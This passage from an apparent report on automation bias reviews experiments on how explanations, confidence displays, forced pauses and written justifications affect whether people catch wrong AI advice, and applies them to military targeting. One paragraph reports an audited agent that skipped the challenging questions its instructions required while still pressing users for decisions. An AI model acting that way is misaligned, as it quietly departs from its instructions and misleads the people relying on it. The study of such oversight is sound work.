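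Most experiments have not supported this. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes one in which 308 American adults answered yes-or-no questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had got right. A fictional assistant called Theta gave each of them eight answers, four of which were wrong. Some answers came with a paragraph of reasons written by ChatGPT, and some with links to three web pages. Without links, the reasons raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. The false override rate therefore fell by 11 percentage points, but the catch rate also fell, by 4.6 points. People who read reasons for a wrong answer also felt more confident in their decision.

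Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found much the same with 240 people who judged used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. An explanation raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that people caught fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. People made better decisions overall, but mainly because they accepted more advice from an AI that was usually right. Even the best group got only 66.9% of the cars right, and would have scored 75% by accepting all the advice.

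Explanations work better when they make the AI's answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues asked 340 people to find the exit of a maze with help from an AI that was right four times in five. Everyone saw which exit the AI suggested, and half also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route ran through a wall. The highlighting led people to accept wrong exits less often on large mazes (50 squares by 50), but made no clear difference on small and medium ones. People who saw it also solved more of the large mazes correctly, so they were not simply rejecting every suggestion.

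Vasconcelos and colleagues think that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by it. Solving a large maze is hard, but following a coloured line to see whether it hits a wall is easy. On a small maze, the line saves little effort. In a later experiment, the explanation gave the same kind of route in words ("left, up, right"). This did not reduce over-reliance in medium mazes, presumably because readers had to trace every step themselves. Higher pay for right answers did reduce it. In these experiments, over-reliance looks more like a decision about where to spend effort than a fixed mental defect.

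The mazes were a favourable case, though, because every wrong answer came with a visible fault, whereas the explanation for the mislabelled water tanker might have none. The truck may really have four axles and stand near an old launch site, so an analyst could agree with every reason the software used to reach its label even though the label is wrong. A button that opens the newest image of the same spot would be more useful than a longer explanation, because the analyst could settle the question by looking.

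The links in the Theta experiment worked a little like that button. Without an explanation, they cut agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%, while agreement with right answers, if anything, rose from 67.2% to 73.4%. But participants opened a link in only about 28% of these cases. When the answer came with both links and an explanation, participants caught only 23.1% of the wrong answers, so the explanation removed most of the benefit.

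### Displayed confidence

A confidence display shows how sure the system is, either as a percentage or by colouring the doubtful parts of an answer. If the display is accurate, users should be able to focus their scrutiny on the cases that need it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested a simple version, a sentence stating the AI's percentage confidence whenever it was unsure. Adding this sentence to an explanation made no significant difference.

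*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports an experiment in which about 400 people answered questions from the American law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o that was wrong half the time, and then answered again. For one group, the researchers coloured the words for which the model's uncertainty was highest. Among people whose first answer differed from the advice, the share who kept their own answer when the advice was bad rose from 44% to 62%. The share who rejected good advice also rose, from 34% to 48%, but this rise was not statistically significant. The colouring seems to have made people warier of the advice in general. Their confidence also grew more when they relied wrongly than when they relied rightly.

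The colours were based on the probability of each word, which can be low when the substance is right but other wordings would also fit, and high when the statement is false. Image detectors have a related weakness, since they may well give a high score to a decoy an enemy built to look like a launcher. A figure of 95% on the screen would then discourage the check that was most needed. Before showing such figures, an army should find out how often labels marked 95% are right in the weather and terrain where its analysts will use them.

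The plainest design in the same experiment did best. A fixed sentence under every answer, beginning "Remember to verify this information", raised the catch rate from 44% to 56% and lowered the false override rate from 34% to 29%. The reminder costs nothing, but the evidence for it is limited. Only the measure combining the two rates improved clearly, and no such improvement appeared when the same people estimated quantities instead of solving logic problems. The researchers who tested the reminder acknowledge that users may learn to ignore a sentence they see every time, and a similar instruction backfired in Peters and Scharlau's experiment.

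### Contrary evidence

Suppose one model identifies a tanker in an image, another infers a launcher from radio signals, and the system combines the two assessments into the label "launcher". The analyst cannot weigh the disagreement because the system does not show it. An obvious remedy is to show the separate assessments, and Mishra and colleagues tested this in a civilian task. Their AI assessed each car once from photographs and once from its specifications, then combined the two assessments. Half of the participants saw only the combined assessment, and the other half also saw the separate ones.

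Showing people that the AI's two assessments conflicted made almost no difference. The catch rate was 46.2% when the interface hid the conflict and 46.7% when it showed it, and acceptance of right advice also barely changed. Showing people that the assessments matched did harm, lowering the catch rate from 37.5% to 25.0%, although it raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%. A match did not make the AI more likely to be right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that it was right 75% of the time whether or not its assessments matched.

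Both assessments came from the same underlying model, so one mistaken assumption could produce both. A screen that lists three reports from one informant as three confirmations in a target file might do more damage than a screen that lists no confirmations.

The experiment only partly tests showing contrary evidence, because nobody told participants what a disagreement meant and neither assessment contained new facts about the car. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, stating what the conflict implies for reliability, and explaining the conflict itself. They did not test this version, but there is a good case for showing the assessments only when they conflict, since agreement lowered the catch rate.

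### Cognitive forcing and withheld advice

An interface can make people pause when they would not check a system's advice unprompted. Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, which required them to click to see the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it.

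When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw the advice at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people with a forcing design. People who rejected the advice did not always find the right answer. On these questions, the forcing groups chose the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw the advice at once and 49% for people who had no AI, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice.

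Forcing also made people reject more good advice. Across all questions, people with and without forcing chose the right ingredient about equally often (57% and 56%). Since the forcing groups did much better when the AI was wrong, they must have done somewhat worse when it was right. The averages imply that their false override rate (how often they rejected correct advice) was about 33%, compared with 28% for the others.

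Buçinca and colleagues provide limited evidence for a second finding they are often cited for, that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most. On five-point scales, people rated the forcing designs slightly lower for trust (3.72 against 3.91) and for wanting to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was statistically significant. People found the forcing designs more complex. The stronger evidence is that people who liked and trusted their system more did worse when it was wrong. This correlation may arise because effective designs irritate their users or because trusting people check less.

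Procurement officers should be careful with user ratings. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe command-and-control studies in which operators preferred realistic three-dimensional icons but performed better with flat symbols. Users' irritation still matters, because staff who hate a step will find ways around it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can raise mental load and worsen performance.

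Forcing also helped some people more than others. On the full task, which required both the right ingredient and the best substitute, only people who enjoy effortful thinking improved significantly when the AI was wrong, and they still got only 11% right. On the simpler first step, the others improved too.

Of the three designs, withholding advice until the user has made a judgment has the clearest military use. An analyst would identify the vehicle in an unmarked image and record the answer before seeing the software's label. The label could not influence that first judgment, and a supervisor could later tell whether the analyst had relied on the software or merely agreed with it. The method might also reduce omission errors, because an analyst who searches the whole picture before any yellow boxes appear might notice a launcher that the software missed. Buçinca and colleagues did not test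 this effect. They also found no significant difference among their three forcing designs, so the 16-point gain is a result for all three combined.

Nor does recording a first answer oblige anyone to keep it, as Rosbach's pathologists showed.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* also tested advice in which GPT-4o argued for an answer without stating it, so users had to work out the recommendation themselves. On the law school questions, the catch rate rose from 44% to 63% and the false override rate from 34% to 42%, but only the rise in the catch rate was statistically significant. When the task was estimating quantities, users had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, and many did not. The share who ignored bad advice altogether rose from 15% to 43%, but the share who ignored good advice rose almost as much, from 9% to 33%.

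### Questions and counter-reasons

A reflection machine asks the user questions instead of recommending anything. Before a colonel approves a strike on a tanker, it might ask what else the vehicle could be, or which missing report would change the decision. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that people are less likely to defer to such a tool than to an ordinary recommender, because it offers no facts to accept. They propose using it at selected decision points in targeting, as an aid to thinking rather than another layer of authorisation.

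They concede that using the machine takes at least a little spare time, which rules it out when a crew has only seconds. They also concede that officers could learn to answer its questions by rote, as people do with checklists. To prevent this, they suggest varying the follow-up questions and tying them to what the officer has written. This is plausible, but it depends on the machine asking good questions.

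*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that a language-model agent told to challenge its users would guard against automation bias. The paper audits an agent that guided people through a career choice in a randomised trial. The agent almost never asked the gently challenging questions its instructions called for. It did follow the instruction to get a decision at each step, and participants who faced more of these demands reported more doubt afterwards. People who answered the same decision questions in a journal showed no such harm. Choosing a career is very different from choosing a target, but an agent that skips the challenge and presses for a decision would be a poor safeguard in a headquarters. Buyers should read transcripts of what an agent asks as well as its instructions.

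Defeaters are reasons, shown on the display, why a recommendation might be wrong. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the basis of the recommendation, for example by noting that the newest image of the building is six years old. A rebutting defeater supports a different conclusion, such as an image taken an hour later that shows people filling buckets from the truck. Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters for countering automation bias, and the used-car experiment gives their view some support. Its participants saw only that two assessments differed, whereas a rebutting defeater would have given them a fact about the car.

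If the model that mistook the tanker for a launcher also searches for counter-evidence to that label, it may overlook the same details again. Too many objections are also a problem. A display that attaches five to every target leaves the analyst to work out the whole identification, and the analyst may start to ignore them. Jovchevski and colleagues leave the right number to further research. They argue for both tools but test neither, so their paper doesn't show how often either would catch an error.

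### Weighing the two rates

The table applies the changes from each experiment to a hypothetical targeting system that is right nine times in ten. The last column uses the earlier formula to give the minimum number of missed targets that one wrongful strike must count as for the design to do more good than harm. For designs that lower the catch rate, the number is a maximum.

| Design | Catch rate | False override rate | Does more good than harm if one wrongful strike is worth |
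|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing (Buçinca and colleagues) | 36% → 52% | about 28% → 33% | more than 2.8 missed targets |
| Conclusion left out, logic questions (*To Rely or Not to Rely?*) | 44% → 63% | 34% → 42% | more than 3.8 |
| Uncertain words coloured (same experiment) | 44% → 62% | 34% → 48% | more than 7 |
| Fixed reminder to verify (same experiment) | 44% → 56% | 34% → 29% | any amount |
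| Source links without explanation (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) | 21.8% → 31.8% | 32.8% → 26.6% | any amount |
| Explanation without links (same experiment) | 21.8% → 17.2% | 32.8% → 21.8% | less than 21.5 |
| Explanation (Mishra and colleagues) | 40.0% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 25.4% | less than 18.4 |
| Separate assessments shown (same experiment) | 41.9% → 35.8% | 30.2% → 25.3% | less than 7.2 |

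The levels cannot be compared across rows, because the tasks differed and the second experiment counted only people who had first disagreed with the advice. Some of the changes could also be due to chance. The directions of the changes are more informative. A commander who thinks a wrongful strike is worse than 22 missed targets should not want explanations of the kind Theta gave, even if analysts find them helpful. Cognitive forcing looks favourable at 2.8 missed targets for each wrongful strike prevented, but the figure rises to about 31 if the system is right 99 times in 100.

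The 2025 and 2026 experiments mostly confirm the older ones. Language models have made explanations more fluent but no easier to check, and people still judge an answer to be better when it comes with reasons, whether or not it is right. The newer experiments also show that links to the evidence can improve both rates, and that displayed agreement can be as persuasive as an explanation.

### Three military tasks

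In Mary Dzindolet's experiments, students did a task close to an image analyst's. They looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an American army post, and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was in the picture, with an automated detector to help them. Students who saw the detector make errors came to distrust even a reliable one. Explaining why it might err removed that distrust, but also raised trust in detectors when it was unwarranted. The explanation was about the detector in general and did not help students find the soldier on a particular slide. Jovchevski and colleagues cite these experiments as early evidence that explanations reinforce trust.

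Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, studied missile retargeting, in which operators redirect missiles to targets that have just appeared. She found automation bias when a decision aid recommended a single course of action. In an experiment that Cummings and colleagues describe, airline pilots who were given a computer's flight plan similarly accepted routes that were much worse than the best available. Both results are evidence against designing a screen that presents only one answer.

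In preliminary work on matching missiles to missions, one display listed detailed data and left most of the sorting to the user, while another showed the problem graphically and used a search algorithm to narrow the choices. Military users complained that the first was too much work and that the second did not show enough detail for them to understand the problem. In a simulation of missile supervision, operators coped with 8 or 12 missiles but did significantly worse with 16, whether new targets came slowly or quickly. At some point, redesigning the display is not enough, and each operator must be given fewer missiles.

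Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested decisions about lethal force directly. Participants saw eight grey aerial pictures for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then returned without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible gave its opinion, and participants answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. They didn't know that the robot's opinions were random.

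| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first judgments | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Judgments reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions about firing that went against the first judgment, after disagreement | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The reversals include wrong first judgments as well as right ones. If first judgments were as accurate in the disagreement trials as overall, people would have given up about 53% of their correct judgments in the laboratory and 70% online. The online estimate may be too high, since Holbrook and colleagues found that people were less likely to abandon a judgment that was right. Either way, people often failed to catch wrong advice, even though they had all committed to an answer before hearing it. The experiment had no group that heard the advice first, so delaying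 the advice may still have helped.

The robot's design hardly mattered. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than a projection of it. Online, people reversed 67.9% of their judgments after a humanlike robot disagreed and 65.1% after a plain machine disagreed using a text box. Removing the face and voice is sensible but will not reduce automation bias much. Online participants rated the robot as more capable at the task than themselves, which fits the explanation that they were deferring to it.

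There is a serious objection to calling these reversals automation bias. The term requires available contrary evidence, and a shaky memory barely counts. Once the symbols had vanished, participants had only their memory to check, and on average they were only about 55% confident in it. Those who changed their answers had been less confident than those who kept them. The experiment is a fair model of an analyst with one poor image and no second source, but a bad model of the colonel, who could open the later picture of the tanker.

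### From volunteers to targeting staffs

Volunteers probably follow wrong advice more often than trained staff would. Many of them could barely do the task. On the law school questions, people were right 36% of the time before they saw any advice, when guessing would have given 20%. The West Point cadets, who were better at their task, followed wrong advice less often than civilians. Expertise reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, since airline pilots and pathologists also followed wrong recommendations in experiments closer to their ordinary work.

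Officers also have different motives from participants in these experiments. Buçinca's participants earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes, and Vasconcelos's maze experiments suggest that people check more when a right answer is worth more to them. An officer deciding whether to kill someone has a far stronger reason to check the system's advice, but may also have a career reason not to overrule it.

People may also trust a machine to identify what is in an image while doubting its moral judgment. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, participants often questioned whether an AI could understand morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None described following the AI blindly. These results differ considerably from Holbrook's, but they are self-reports, and few people would admit in writing to obeying a machine without thinking.

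Time pressure is harder to allow for. People spent about half a minute longer on Theta's wrong answers when the answers came with links. An analyst with seven minutes for each nomination has time for that, and probably for a 30-second wait. An air defence crew with 15 seconds has time for neither, so its interface can only make the important evidence visible at a glance.

The direction of the main effects is more likely to carry over to military use than their size, because explanations raised acceptance among people answering trivia, pricing cars and looking for soldiers. The effect of cognitive forcing is less certain to carry over, because participants met a wrong suggestion in every fourth picture and the session ended before they could get used to the extra step. An analyst who has worked for months with a system that rarely fails may well spend a compulsory 30-second wait reading messages.

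## Alert overrides and written justification

A justification rule requires an analyst to give a written reason for a decision, unlike a compulsory wait, which the analyst can spend reading messages. Hospitals have collected such reasons for millions of drug warnings, and some courts collect them when judges depart from a risk score. Results vary widely, partly because the rules differ on which decisions need a reason.

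### Four rules and the choices they favour

A rejection rule requires reviewers to give a reason only when they reject the machine's recommendation, and an approval rule only when they accept it. A two-sided rule requires a reason for every decision. A sampling rule requires reasons for a random selection of cases that reviewers cannot predict.

To see which choice is quickest under each rule, suppose a click takes five seconds, opening and studying the latest image takes 60, and writing a reason takes another 60. The reason must mention something visible in the image, so nobody can write one honestly without looking at it. The sampling rule picks one decision in ten, after the click.

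| Seconds per nomination | Approve unseen | Look, then approve | Look, then reject | Reject unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 5 | 65 | 65 | 5 |
| Rejection rule | 5 | 65 | 125 | not possible |
| Approval rule | not possible | 125 | 65 | 5 |
| Two-sided rule | not possible | 125 | 125 | not possible |
| Sampling rule (average) | 17 | 71 | 71 | 17 |

Under the rejection rule, an analyst who receives the water tanker labelled "launcher" can approve it in five seconds without opening the image. Opening the image takes a minute, and if it shows a tanker, the analyst must spend another minute writing and signing an explanation that a superior may dispute. Approval requires no explanation. An analyst who has been through this a few times has a reason not to open the image.

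Some evidence suggests that small burdens like these matter. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people reviewed an AI's annotations and were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort.

Under the approval rule, an analyst has to open the image to approve the strike honestly, because the written reason must describe it. Once the image is open, the analyst can plainly see people filling buckets from the truck, and rejecting the strike is now a minute quicker than approving it. But rejecting a target without looking still takes five seconds, so a tired analyst could clear a queue that way and drive up the false override rate, although a commander who wants targets would probably notice.

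The two-sided rule removes both shortcuts. At 125 seconds each, 1,000 nominations would take about 35 hours of analysts' time, compared with about 20 hours under the sampling rule if analysts looked at every nomination. But the extra effort sampling requires does little to discourage analysts from approving nominations without looking, which still takes only 17 seconds on average. Sampling also needs some consequence for an analyst who turns out to have no reason for a decision.

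Requiring written justification only helps if analysts give honest reasons. If "matches known profile" is acceptable, an analyst can satisfy the approval rule without thinking about the case, by pasting that phrase into every file or having a chatbot write something longer.

A rule that makes people open the image may still help considerably. In three studies in Skitka's NASA report, students read about a computer's recommendation that conflicted with a gauge reading, and were told how reliable each was. They showed no general preference for the computer. Skitka inferred that people in the flight simulator had followed wrong instructions mostly because they had not looked at other information. But in Bahner's spacecraft experiment, some students looked at every relevant reading and still followed the wrong diagnosis.

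In two of Skitka's studies, students also tended to follow whichever source recommended action. When they had to decide whether to shut down a nuclear reactor, this tendency was stronger if inaction might expose the public to radiation. A target nomination is a recommendation to act, so an officer who fears that a launcher will fire tomorrow may accept weaker evidence for striking it than for leaving it alone. Requiring written justification for rejections would add paperwork to the choice the officer may already be less inclined to make.

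### Reasons before and after the decision

Someone who writes down a reason before deciding can still change their mind. A colonel who cannot complete the sentence "this is a launcher because" will notice the problem while the strike can still be stopped. If the reason is written afterwards, the writer has a decision to defend and may know how it turned out. A colonel who approves a strike in the morning and explains it that evening, after seeing the footage, will probably remember the evidence differently, even without meaning to deceive anyone.

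Doctors who explain why they overrode an alert are closer to the second position. The warning normally appears after they have chosen the drug, so they are defending an existing prescription.

A requirement to give written reasons can improve the original decision only if the analyst knows about it beforehand. An analyst who hears on Friday that Monday's approvals need explaining cannot have checked more carefully on Monday because of it. The analyst could still write the reasons afterwards, but for the sampling rule to improve decisions, analysts would have to know about it in advance.

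These arguments about timing are not findings. The experiments below test the effects of expecting to answer for a decision or having to write reasons, but they don't compare reasons written before a decision with reasons written after it.

### Accountable for what?

*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports the classic experiment. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not accountable. Accountability for other goals, such as responding quickly, did not help.

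Omission errors fell, although lessons about automation bias had not reduced them. Someone who expects to answer for the whole session has a reason to keep scanning even when the machine gives no alert. The other result is just as useful to a commander, because a headquarters that ranks its analysts by targets processed per day already holds them accountable, but for a goal that gives them no reason to check.

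Unlike with students, imposing accountability on professional pilots in a cockpit simulator had no significant effect on their performance (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, *Automation bias*). Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, whatever the researchers had told them. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same link in both students and pilots. Perhaps professionals already feel responsible, and telling them they are accountable adds nothing. Or conscientious people may both feel accountable and check their instruments, without one causing the other. Officers resemble pilots more than students, so commanders can't count on the gains seen in students.

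Of these experiments, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017) came closest to a military task. It gave 52 undergraduates a simulated combat identification task with an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. The result is consistent with better checking, since careful reviewers should be less affected by an aid's errors.

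However, being more careful can take more time. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) reports that in an experiment with 40 people, those who expected to justify their strategy worked more slowly. Wilkins wrote in a 2019 thesis that there was "surprisingly little research" on how accountability works when people deal with automation instead of each other.

Newer work has not settled the matter. *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six experiments with 1,370 people, mostly set in imagined customer-service jobs. In one, 200 people checked four AI-written advertisements for a clothing shop against a list of facts. Two of the advertisements contained errors, such as a claim that the shop was open around the clock. Some participants had to verify everything thoroughly, justify their decisions and submit the work to a manager. Others had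 to do only a basic check, and nobody reviewed their work.

People who felt less accountable reported more complacency, and complacent people accepted more of the wrong advertisements but not more of the right ones. The pattern held among 160 retail workers. But accountability had no significant direct effect on what people accepted in either experiment. The analysis also appears to use people's ratings of how accountable they felt, not their randomly assigned groups. If so, it has the same problem as the pilots' self-reports. The demanding condition also combined verification, justification and a manager's review, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

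Le and Kunz also distinguish accountability for results from accountability for following a procedure. In their last experiment, on a warranty claim, accountability for results weakened the link between complacency and a tendency to accept errors. An officer who is accountable only for procedure can fill in every box and still approve a wrong target. To hold officers accountable for results, a targeting staff would need to plant test cases with known answers.

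### A direct test of written reasons

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested the effect of a single rule, which required people to give a reason whether they accepted or rejected advice. Students in an American data science course each wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 returned eight suggestions for improving it. The researchers made four of them bad on purpose. One cited an invented theory with invented references, and another drew a false conclusion from possible results. In the main comparison, 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, while another 64 also had to write a brief reason each time.

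| | Click only | Click and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Catch rate | 35% | 59% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| False override rate | 19% | 14% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Both rates improved, although the fall in false overrides could be due to chance. Few of the interface designs in the previous section improved both. The experiment also tested the effect of extra clicks separately from that of written reasons. In a third group, students could accept the whole list at once, and 32% did. When students had to decide on each item separately, 31% still accepted the whole list. An extra approval button for each target would probably have no more effect.

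The students' reasons were often poor. Those who accepted flawed suggestions often wrote something like "worth adding" or repeated the benefits claimed in the AI's suggestion. Some students gave "Not really necessary" as their reason for rejecting every flawed suggestion. Of those who rejected the invented theory, only 14 mentioned a factual problem, while 18 rejected it solely because it did not suit their argument. Those 18 were right to reject it, but the same reasoning would lead them to reject a genuine theory that contradicted them. An analyst working on a targeting file would be reasoning the same way if they rejected the launcher label because launchers are not expected in that district.

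Tao and colleagues acknowledge that such thin reasons may have helped because writing them took extra time, or because the request for reasons hinted that some suggestions were bad. A hint alone should have made students reject more of the good suggestions too, but they didn't. Extra time is harder to rule out. Excluding those who accepted everything, students who wrote reasons took a median of 297 seconds over the eight suggestions, compared with 121 for the others, or 22 seconds more per suggestion. At 1,000 nominations a day, that would add about six hours of daily work.

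Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than a military staff would accept from its targeting software, so the students had more to write about than an analyst who sees one bad suggestion in ten. The experiment also lasted only one class. Hospitals provide more evidence on whether a person's hundredth written reason is as useful as the eighth.

### Drug warnings in hospitals

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software may warn that the drug interacts with or duplicates another, or could harm a patient with weak kidneys. The doctor can usually override the warning, and many systems ask for a reason. Such rejection rules don't always make users defer to the software, since doctors override most warnings. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, counted 4.4 million alerts, of which users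 overrode 95%.

Hospitals and targeting cells differ in the total effort that agreeing and disagreeing take. A clinician can override a drug alert in a second or two by choosing "will monitor as recommended" from a menu, while heeding it means finding another drug. In a targeting cell, agreeing with the machine takes a click, and disagreeing may mean explaining a gap in the next day's strike plan. Requiring a written justification for rejecting a recommendation would therefore add to the effort of what is already the harder choice, whereas in a hospital it only slightly offsets the ease of overriding.

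Doctors also override warnings because most warnings are not worth heeding. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* reviewed 382 warnings for drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, and found only 7.3% clinically relevant. If *p* is 0.073 in the earlier formula, someone who overrides every warning is right about 93% of the time. The sample came from the less useful kinds of alert, so the figure does not describe hospital software in general, but it shows why a high override rate does not prove carelessness.

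Reviews of individual overrides have found many of them inappropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* classified 158 of 496 overrides of drug-interaction warnings in primary care, nearly a third, as inappropriate. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found that only 85 of 289 overrides of alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys were appropriate. These rates depend on the type of alert and the reviewers' criteria. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) is a systematic review prompted by rising override rates, which had raised doubts about both the software and patients' safety.

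Reviewers can learn little from the recorded reasons. At the Saudi hospitals, nobody recorded or selected a reason for 37.7% of overrides, well over a million. In the primary care study, doctors chose "other" 98 times and explained what they meant in only 18 cases. The most common reason, at 44%, was that the doctor would monitor the patient as recommended. That is more a promise than a reason, and it can be useful if someone later looks for the test result. Without that check, a doctor can easily select it and not follow through, as an officer could with "will confirm before strike".

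Alert fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from too many warnings, especially irrelevant ones. The inpatient wards at the Saudi hospitals generated 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered. In the kidney study, prescribers who received 20 or fewer of the alerts studied over three years overrode 70% of them on average. The 40 who received more than 20 overrode 90.5%. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but those 40 may also have treated sicker patients, whose risks they had already weighed.

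Planning software could produce the same effect if it marked every file with "image may be outdated" or "civilians possible". Having to give written reasons can also wear people out. Late in a shift, an analyst who has already written 80 good explanations will probably start reusing one generic sentence.

### A near hard stop

If people click past warnings, the software can refuse to proceed. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a randomised trial of 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals, published in 2010. The trial focused on orders combining the blood thinner warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic that can increase warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. In one group, ordering both drugs triggered a nearly hard stop, which clinicians could usually lift only by calling the pharmacy. The other group worked under the hospitals' standard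 practice.

Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of 57.2% of hard-stop alerts, as intended, compared with 13.5% under standard practice. Few measures in this field have changed behaviour as much. But four patients in the hard-stop group had to wait for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The university's review board ended the trial after six months because of these delays, according to Penn Medicine, although none of the four came to harm.

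The hard-stop group had 194 alerts and 111 desired responses, about 85 more than the standard rate would have produced. There was one serious delay for about every 21 extra orders stopped. Whether the benefit outweighed the harm depends on how many of the 85 patients would have bled, which the trial could not show. The review board evidently thought the delays in urgent treatment were too serious for the trial to continue.

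A wrong hard stop would do far more harm to a crew with a missile approaching than to a staff planning a strike. The number of stops also matters. Strom told HCPLive that hard alerts "should be used extremely judiciously" (*Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good?*), and gave the example of a pregnant woman prescribed isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects. The closest military equivalent is a building on the no-strike list. A low confidence score is a poor reason for a hard stop, because it would block many sound nominations and staff would learn the quickest way around it.

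### Judges and risk scores

In 2011 Kentucky made release without cash bail the default for defendants whom a risk score rated low or moderate. Judges could still require cash bail, but they had to give a reason for overriding the default. The reform's supporters expected it to reduce detention.

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) examined how judges used risk scores in Kentucky and in Virginia, which used them in sentencing. The tools recommended less incarceration for a large share of defendants, but the reforms had little to no impact on incarceration rates, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, which summarises the research. As in the hospitals, having to give a reason did not ensure that people followed the recommendation.

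Incentives probably explain some of this. A judge who releases a defendant may end up in the newspapers if that person commits a violent crime, while nobody learns that a detained defendant would have been harmless. Writing a short reason takes little effort if it avoids that risk. Targeting officers face nearly the opposite incentives. If they reject a real launcher and it kills soldiers, their own headquarters will know within hours, but a wrongful strike may come to light months later or not at all. Requiring written reasons for rejections could therefore make officers defer to the system, even though it did not have that effect on judges.

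Overrides can also follow a pattern that no single reason reveals. The Pretrial Justice Institute (2025) reports that New York City's tool recommended release without conditions for 88% of defendants from 2021 to 2023, with consistent results across racial groups. Judges followed those recommendations in 51% of nonviolent felony cases and 30% of violent ones. In the violent cases, they released 43% of white defendants without conditions, compared with 32% of Hispanic and 26% of Black defendants. Each decision may have had a plausible explanation, so a supervisor would see the difference only by counting. The same is true when a targeting cell rejects weak target nominations in one town and approves similar ones in another.

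### A sample protocol for a targeting cell

The protocol below is for planned strikes, with a short exception for self-defence. "Tested" would mean tried on a military targeting staff, and none of the experiments above did that. "Tested only elsewhere" means that an experiment tried something similar on other people or another task.

| Element | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First judgment | The analyst identifies the object in an unmarked image and records the answer before seeing the software's label | Tested only elsewhere: Buçinca's meal experiment, pooled with two other designs |
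| Who may override | Anyone who handles the file may reject it or send it back without permission; only a named officer may approve | Untested |
| What to record | A written reason for every approval and every rejection | Tested only elsewhere: Tao and colleagues' students |
| Content of the reason | One dated observation that is missing from the software's summary, and the best argument against the decision | Untested |
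| Timing | The approve and reject buttons stay locked until the reason is complete | Untested as a choice of timing |
| Hard stop | Only for sites on the no-strike list, or when no image is less than 24 hours old; a duty lawyer can lift it by telephone | Tested only elsewhere: Strom's prescribing trial |
| Self-defence | A crew under attack acts first and records its reasons within 12 hours | Untested |
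| Accountability | The commander announces before the shift that staff answer for accuracy, including wrong rejections, and does not rank them by output | Tested only elsewhere: helped students, no clear effect on pilots |
| Review | By the end of the next day, an officer outside the strike chain checks a random 5% of decisions, judging the evidence before seeing what the cell decided | Untested |
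| Known answers | A monthly exercise with planted right and wrong nominations measures each analyst's catch rate and false override rate | Tested only elsewhere: Bahner's planted failures reduced later errors of the same kind |

In the tanker case, the analyst would look at the unmarked image and write "tanker, hose at rear" before the label "launcher" appeared. The analyst could still defer to the label, but approval would require a dated observation from outside the summary. The obvious source is the image taken an hour later, which shows the buckets. The same observation would serve as the reason for rejecting the label, so disagreeing would take no more writing than agreeing.

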